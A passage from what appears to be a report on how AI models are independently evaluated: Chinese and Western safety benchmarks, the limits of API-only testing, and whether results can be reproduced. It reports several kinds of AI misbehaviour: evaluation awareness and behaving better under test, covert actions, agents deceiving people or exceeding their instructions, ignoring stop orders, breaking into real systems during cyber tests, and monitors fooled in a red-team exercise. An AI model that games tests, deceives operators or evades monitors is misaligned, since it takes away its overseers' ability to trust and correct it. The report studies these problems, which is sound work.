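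The table is probably more reliable than the text, which repeats several conclusions from 2025 almost word for word and names ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although two others have lower scores in the table. If the table is correct, AI agents had begun to get past the kind of defence that stopped every model in 2025. Grok-4, one of the two models that scored below Seed-OSS, exploited only one of the 17 single flaws. Much smaller models exploited more, so its score may reflect refusals or a fault in the set-up.

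### The ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has built a much wider suite. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 94 dimensions, from privacy and hate speech to robots, laboratory science and the loss of human control. The researchers tested 22 models with their own questions, existing benchmarks and five jailbreak methods.

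Their clearest results are for ordinary harmful content. The table shows the share of requests to which selected models gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Developer's country | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 3.00% | 2.40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 0.33% | 9.60% |
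| Qwen3-max | China | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | China | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Most of these models have similar rates of harmful answers on plain requests. The rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests, 50 in each of six categories, so 0.33% would be a single harmful answer. Even a model with no harmful answers in 300 could have a true rate of about 1%. The differences are much larger under jailbreaks, and some rankings reverse. Llama 4 Maverick looks slightly safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on plain requests but less safe under jailbreaks.

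Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 looks safer or more dangerous than its predecessor, Kimi K2, depending on the subject of the test. It is among the safest models in the table and far more resistant to jailbreaks than Kimi K2, which gave harmful answers to 18% of the attacks. But on hazardous science, it did worse than Kimi K2 even without a jailbreak. Its rate of harmful answers was 28.2% in biology, up from 19.3% for Kimi K2, and 24.7% in chemistry, up from 8.9%.

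Some of the suite's more dramatic results warrant caution. Tong and colleagues report critical risks in "scalable oversight", which concerns plausible but wrong answers that a human supervisor might not catch. They measured it with GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. Fourteen of the 21 models with a result had a "violation rate" between 74% and 79%, close to the 75% error rate expected from random guessing. Yet all five models for which CAISI published GPQA scores in 2025 answered at least 71% of the questions correctly. The most likely explanation is a scoring problem, not a failure shared by most of the industry.

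Results varied more on the test of whether an agent obeys a human who tells it to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time. Those two results could be a serious finding about loss of control, or both models may have misunderstood the test in the same way. The table also lists failure rates of 0.09% for Kimi K2.5 and 0.11% for Qwen3-max. Every other entry in the column is a whole number, so these are probably 9% and 11%, written as fractions by mistake. If the printed figures were correct, these two Chinese models would have the lowest failure rates of all the models tested.

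### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT runs its AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations through a national industry alliance. According to CAICT's 2025 research report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*), the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It covers legal and political "red lines", data security and social ethics. These red lines are limits on content, whereas Shanghai AI Lab uses the term for catastrophic outcomes.

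CAICT reorganised the benchmark in 2025 around content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. The frontier-risk category makes it more similar to the tests from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A separate set for coding models has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, built partly from real open-source code.

The report gives overall findings but no scores for named models. For example, it says that language models produce false information in more than 10% of their outputs, and that the rate is more than 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. Because the models aren't named, customers can't use these figures to choose one, and outsiders can't check them.

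CAICT is not always an outside monitor. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for testing in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

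The benchmark's great advantage is that CAICT maintains it. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that, of three major Chinese safety benchmarks checked, only CAICT's seemed to be updated regularly. Certificates give companies a reason to return each year, which a university's leaderboard does not.

### European and US suites

Academic suites in Europe and the United States mostly measure how a model behaves in conversation. COMPL-AI, a project led by ETH Zurich, translates the principles of the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements and assigns existing benchmarks to them. Its first study, in 2024, covered 12 models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The suite can help a company see where it might fall short of the law, but it wasn't designed to detect whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

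Stanford University launched HELM Safety in the same year. It combines five benchmarks on harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias, one of which also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Concordia AI's launch findings did not include such a check. Phare, from the French company Giskard, covers false information, bias, harmful advice and jailbreaks in English, French and Spanish.

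The launch results of COMPL-AI and HELM Safety are now two years old and describe models that few people still use. A suite can stay useful if somebody pays to test each new model, but universities get more credit for inventing a benchmark than for maintaining one.

Industry groups have more money to maintain test suites but are less independent of the developers. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, assesses 12 categories of hazard. CAICT cites it alongside its own benchmark as an example of how to quantify safety.

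Individuals can also test a new model quickly. Agarwal (2026) published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* on 10 August, less than four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The audit covers honesty, persuasion, jailbreaks, hazardous knowledge and several other subjects, and compares the model with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Agarwal ran Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and then from the published weights on another company's servers with reasoning off and no filter. The comparison suggests how much a user's choice of service can matter, but it can't isolate the filter's effect because the reasoning setting and the host also changed. A run from the published weights with reasoning on would help separate the effect of reasoning from the rest.

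### Which risks and languages each region covers

The Chinese suites give more attention to catastrophic risks than the Western ones do. Shanghai AI Lab tests hacking, self-replication and scheming, and the Beijing group includes existential risk, while COMPL-AI and HELM Safety concentrate on bias and harmful content. This is mainly because the work is divided differently, rather than because China takes catastrophic risks more seriously. In Britain and the United States, government institutes and non-profits such as METR do most of the work on dangerous capabilities, so universities have less reason to repeat it. In China, publicly funded laboratories test for dangerous capabilities as well as for bias and harmful content.

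Two gaps are more likely to reflect real differences between the regions. First, CAICT tests whether models comply with Chinese law and political limits, while CAISI treats agreement with the Communist Party's positions as a fault, so the same answer about Taiwan could raise a model's score on CAICT's tests and lower it on CAISI's. Second, only the European suites measure models against the AI Act.

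These suites all cover few languages. Shanghai AI Lab tests cybersecurity knowledge in both Chinese and English, but its instructions for the hacking exercises are in English. Refusals of dangerous requests could vary with language, as Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship did in CAISI's test, and a suite in only one language would not detect the difference.

### Whether monitors favour their own country's models

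Nobody appears to have measured whether monitors rate their own country's models more favourably. Results so far show no obvious favouritism in China. Tong and colleagues, at a Beijing institute, rank Claude models safest and give a DeepSeek model the worst jailbreak result in the table above. They also rank DeepSeek's models overall close behind Claude and level with OpenAI's, which is more favourable than CAISI's assessment. However, CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models with a different jailbreak, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with nationality.

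Shanghai AI Lab's cyber results are harder to check for national bias, because a high score means a model is both more dangerous and more capable. A patriotic tester might want its own country's models to score low, to look safe, or high, to look advanced. In both editions, a Claude model scored highest for autonomous attacks. CAISI has also found US models ahead in hacking, so Chinese and US testers agree on this point.

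A proper measurement of national bias would compare the gap each monitor finds between Chinese and US models, rather than the raw scores. Suppose a Chinese monitor gives Chinese models an average safety score of 70 and US models 80, while a US monitor gives them 60 and 85. Both rate the US models higher, the Chinese monitor by 10 points and the US monitor by 25. The 15-point difference could mean that either monitor favours its own country's models, or that they used different tests. If both ran the same questions on the same versions of the models, with the same filters and scoring, different tests could no longer explain the difference. Testers from a third country could then help to show which monitor was less accurate.

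Much of the material needed for such a comparison is already public. Shanghai AI Lab runs many of its tests on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and Tong and colleagues have released their benchmark for anyone to use.

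## What deeper access finds that an API does not

Two monitors that run the same questions on the same models can check each other for bias, but they can't find out what they both miss by testing only from outside. Critics of black-box testing argue that it misses too much to support any strong claim that a model is safe.

The AI researcher Stephen Casper and co-authors made this argument in 2024. Casper also helped write the 2026 paper that proposed the access levels AL1 to AL3, in which Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads testers to miss dangerous capabilities, and that testers with little information about a model struggle to check what its developer reports. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) goes further and asks evaluators to assume that a model's ability to recognise tests affects every black-box result. Apollo Research has an interest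 in this, because it tests unreleased models for the large developers and would receive the deeper access it asks for.

### Why a clean result proves little

Failing to elicit a dangerous capability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, yet a claim of safety has to hold for every prompt and budget an attacker might use. Testers with deeper access can reduce this uncertainty, for example by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained without refusals. They may also be able to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which is hard to spot through an API because a sandbagging model and an incapable one can give identical wrong answers.

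Outputs also reveal little about why a model behaved as it did. For example, raw reasoning might show whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ignored or misunderstood the orders to stop in the ForesightSafety Bench. Apollo Research treats such reasoning as one sign of whether deception is deliberate or accidental. The cause matters because a monitor can rewrite a confusing test, but only the developer can retrain a closed model that understands an order to stop and carries on anyway.

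Some models can also tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and they sometimes behave better in tests than in real use. Running more queries doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces only random error. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of a monitor's tests. The monitor will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Ten thousand runs would give that figure a small margin of error, but it would still be less than a third of the rate in real use.

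Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Comparisons on the same model

The best evidence on evaluation awareness comes from experiments that an API customer could not have run. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning in a separate comparison lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb its behavior in other ways, but the two changes went in opposite directions, as they should if awareness of the test was the cause.

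A black-box tester would have reported the 13.2%, little more than half the rate without that reasoning. The tester would have seriously underestimated the problem but still noticed it. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it would be much more worrying, because black-box tests might find nothing.

Anthropic more directly compared reading a model's words with examining its internal activity. Apollo Research reports that Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed unspoken signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning might miss even the spoken cases. An internal sign of suspicion doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, but when Anthropic suppressed the relevant activity in this model and in Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned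 behavior increased somewhat.

These experiments show that black-box results can mislead, but not how often they lead to the wrong verdict. To measure that, two equally skilled teams would have to assess the same model, one with a customer's account and the other with full access, and compare conclusions. Apollo Research offers no such study. It argues from the experiments that evaluators should always get white-box access when they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness. That argument is reasonable for loss of control but weaker for misuse, where many of the questions are about what a customer can get a model to do.

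Testers with special access can also find behavior that safeguards would hide. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model, has those safeguards on, so its customers might never see such behavior. The incident also shows that deeper access can itself be dangerous. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

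### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR carried out the broadest assessment with inside access in February and March 2026. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the resulting Frontier Risk Report, which is mainly about "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR reached three conclusions:

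- Agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

An outsider could have produced some of METR's evidence on what AI agents can do. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Anyone with the tasks and enough money could repeat such tests on public models. But METR's conclusion covers unreleased models used inside the companies, and customers can't query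 those models or see how they are used.

Agents' motives are harder to study from outside. METR relied on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

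METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. Outside monitors depend heavily on such benchmarks, including the honesty test MASK. MASK may still be useful, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a company's agents are trustworthy at work.

An API user could not have established that agents were unable to hide a large rogue deployment, because that finding depends on the companies' defences. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But those monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had.

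That difference matters because the most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their plans. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. It drew on private information about the models' architecture and on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the companies' word, although METR also ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

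An outsider could have made a version of the forecast by extending the trend in public models, but would not have known how far ahead the internal models were. METR's approach also addresses the risk better than testing each model at launch, because a model can cause harm inside a company before customers can use it. METR argues that an evaluator could periodically repeat such an assessment of a whole company.

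### What companies' private information changed

Some of the clearest comparisons between less and more access involve documents instead of models. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

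Anthropic's public wording was defensible but left out how close the estimate was to two. Inside information also changed METR's view of the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

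METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times.

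Outsiders can also see a speed-up in the public scores, but they can't tell whether it came from AI, more computing power or more researchers. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic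 had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An API customer would have had no reason to revise that view, because Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents does not affect the answers the customer receives. Customers also can't see whether a company applies the same safeguards to everybody. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people with access to these platforms generated some 133 million exchanges. A monitor that tested the filters through the API during that period could have found them working perfectly.

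The August report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic did not plan to sell. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A monitor that rated every model on the market would still have missed the most capable one Anthropic had.

An evaluator's request for access can itself reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for the evaluator METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

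### What evaluators give up for access

Companies that give evaluators deeper access usually control part of what the public learns. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

By contrast, METR's November assessment of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help rival developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.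 METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for a higher standard, under which outside scientists could judge the evidence for themselves and would have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. Publishing the evidence would also let readers tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this standard in an earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of it.

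OpenAI agreed to admit four outside assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. A team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can disclose the refusal.

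Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so four months is a great improvement. But the company still influences what the assessors examine. METR, for example, will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

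Money is another possible influence. The independence criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Goodfire has a closer commercial relationship with the company it will assess. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

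Funding can also compromise a benchmark whose published scores anyone can understand. OpenAI commissioned the core of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time that OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers or that Epoch AI changed a result, but it gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors that readers initially had no way of knowing about.

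Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check even without payment, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, METR has too few staff, and some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges says that in financial auditing, such ties could disqualify an accountant.

The objection about authority is the strongest, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to continue has a reason to avoid offending it. METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 edition, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such findings can't show how often evaluators' ties to companies soften their conclusions, and the public might never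 learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

Outside monitors avoid most of these constraints. They choose their own questions, publish without the developer's approval and can show readers the evidence. They test the product that customers use, with its filters on, whereas a tester who has the filters switched off learns little about how well they work. This makes outside testing the better source for some claims about misuse. An API tester can often disprove a claim that a model or a company is safe but can't prove it, and some of these claims can't be tested through an API at all.

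| Claim | What an API test can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public model can carry out a certain dangerous task | Support it | One genuine success is enough |
| Customers can get harmful help despite the safeguards | Support it | The monitor tests the same product |
| Public models are getting better at long tasks | Support it | The monitor can run successive models on the same tasks |
| A model is unable to help an attacker | Only weaken it | A success disproves it, but a failure may be a refusal or the result of poor elicitation |
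| A model does not deceive its operators | Only weaken it | A lie disproves it, but the model may behave better in tests |
| A provider's filters stop every jailbreak | Only weaken it | Nobody can try every possible attack |
| A company's most capable internal model is safe | Nothing | Customers cannot query it |
| A company would catch agents running without permission | Nothing | The answer depends on its internal monitoring and security |
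| A company applies its filters to everyone with access | Nothing | Customers see only their own route to the model |
| AI is causing most of a company's research speed-up | Nothing | The answer requires internal data on staff, computing power and AI use |

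## Whether the results can be repeated

Other people can rely on a monitor's result only if a second tester can check it. Two honest testers often get different scores for what they believe is the same model. They may have tested different versions, run the test in different ways, or received different outputs by chance.

### Different models behind one name

Providers change what their APIs serve, often without announcing it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within three months.

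OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes, while 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks had nine. Nobody has confirmed the 37 detected changes. Of the four providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two would not give details.

Old versions also disappear. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Together AI announced this in its changelog, but a tester who missed the notice and reran an old script would have rated the wrong model. Anyone can still download the old Mistral weights, but once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can't repeat any test of it.

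Faults can change a model's behavior too. Chauvin and Lalanne cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A model that normally scores 80% but only 40% on affected requests would score about 74% on a test run at that peak.

The product around a model can get worse while the API stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Anthropic's coding tool in March and April 2026 that did not affect the API or the model's weights. Anthropic says its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. An outside monitor testing only through the API could not have found them.

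Results for open-weight models can also depend on which company hosts them. Epoch AI ran several of these models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Hosts did noticeably worse with a newer model than with established ones, which is a problem for monitors who want to test new models quickly.

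Moonshot AI also found widespread differences between its Kimi models on its own API and the versions hosted by other companies. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company released a set of tests that customers can use to check a host.

Even on identical hardware, the software that runs the model can affect results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five small and medium-sized models on six programs with the same weights and settings. One model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the program. The programs nearly always ranked the five models in the same order, so the choice of program matters most for close comparisons and for absolute thresholds such as Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which program they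 used.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose to run a compressed version called FP8, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check for errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence about the agent tests, because exam questions do not test the tools and long conversations that agents depend on. Z.ai's public API might still behave differently, as CAISI warns.

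### Different ways of running one test

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on these tests, within three points of Claude Opus 4.8, so the prompt alone could determine which model scored higher. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those in CAISI's May report, which suggests that CAISI reused them and gave the new prompt only to GLM-5.2. A developer's prompt helps show the best its model can do, but a fair comparison would give every model its own best prompt.

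Agent tests also use a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Testers can also use different sets of tasks. CAISI describes the benchmark as having 489 problems, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the original 500 in one evaluation because of infrastructure problems.

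A token budget limits how much a model can read and write before the tester stops it. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on its hacking exercises and PortBench. "Weighted" means each output token counts in full, while input tokens count for much less. A tester who also set the limit at one million but counted every token equally would give the model a much smaller budget.

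An agent's results also depend on the machine it works on. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic varied the computing resources available to agents. Moderate increases mainly prevented spurious crashes, but larger ones let agents solve problems they had failed before.

Many tests also use a second AI model as a grader. CAISI used model graders to judge whether answers to its safeguard questions were "fully compliant", so another tester with a stricter grader could report a lower compliance rate for the same answers.

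Finally, an agent's score can vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs to measure this variation. The table compares the size of these effects.

| What differed | Model and test | Difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the API | A MiniMax model on tau-bench, simulated customer service | 23 points | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |
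| Software running the model | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, school mathematics | 62% to 78% | Pape and colleagues |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-Bench Verified | Up to 15% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Verified | Up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Developer's prompt | GLM-5.2 on mathematics tests | 5–10% | CAISI |
| Computing resources | Agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | ZenML |
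| Only the run | Three models on SWE-Bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

The company hosting a model can affect its test scores as much as the scaffold does. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) includes a chart by Artificial Analysis in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 80% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test through Amazon and 93.3% through eight other hosts.

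These are mostly the largest effects the researchers found, so two careful testers' results should typically differ by less. Epoch AI also found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores and those reported by leading developers. GPQA is easy to repeat because it needs no tools and each multiple-choice question has one correct answer.

### Checking which model an API serves

A monitor can test statistically whether an API serves the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for open-weight models that needs only the text of the answers. It is a two-sample test, meaning that it asks whether two sets of data come from the same source:

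1. The auditor chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues' main set had 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects 250 answers from the published weights, running them independently of the API, and another 250 from the API with the same settings.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character.
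4. The program calculates D = R + A − 2B. Here R is the average match between two reference answers, A is the average match between two API answers, and B is the average match between one of each.
5. To learn how large D gets by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference weights.
6. If fewer than 1% of those repeats give a D as large as the API's, the test rejects the claim that the two sources are the same.

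Suppose R is 12, A is 14 and B is 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6, because the answers from each source resemble one another more than they resemble the other source's answers. If the API served the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

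A flag doesn't prove that a host cheated, because compression, a watermark or a bug can also change the answers. The test can also miss changes. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, it had a median 77% chance of detecting a change, but a much lower chance of detecting a switch to 16-bit weights.

Two problems remained. Honest hosts choose different settings, which can make the same model look like a different one, and a dishonest host can send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both by running the advertised model locally and measuring how unlikely it would be to give each API answer. Different settings tend to shift these measurements together, so the method adjusts for a shared shift and then counts the answers that still look unusually unlikely. It raises an alarm only if there are more of these than honest settings would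 produce.

When a related model answered a tenth of 200 requests and answers were short, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution in 33% of audits of a Qwen model and 89% of audits of a Gemma model. An adapted version of the 2024 test never detected it. Mei and colleagues adapted that test themselves, so the comparison may favour their method. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, their method detected at most 7% of cases with long answers.

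Both methods need the model's weights, so they can't establish which closed model an API is serving. A customer can still test whether a closed model has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and Le Merrer's method sends the single letter "x" many times and compares the average log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and Le Merrer could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log-probabilities the method needs.

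Their later method, developed with Lalanne, needs only the model's reply. It searches for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the words stop appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the redirected Mistral model. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. These methods can detect that a model changed, but not what changed or whether the model became more dangerous.

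Unofficial resellers are a much greater risk than official APIs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these resellers. Many of the papers were by authors in regions where US developers do not sell access. Of 24 endpoints tested from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness ranged from slightly below the official figure to nearly twice as high, so a monitor who relied on a reseller could underestimate or overestimate a model's harmfulness.

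A provider determined to cheat could defeat many of these checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Prompts that resemble ordinary traffic make this harder. A stronger check, such as *DiFR* (2025), compares the API's answer with one generated locally from the same random seed, but this requires the provider's cooperation, which an outside monitor usually can't count on.

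### How much is chance

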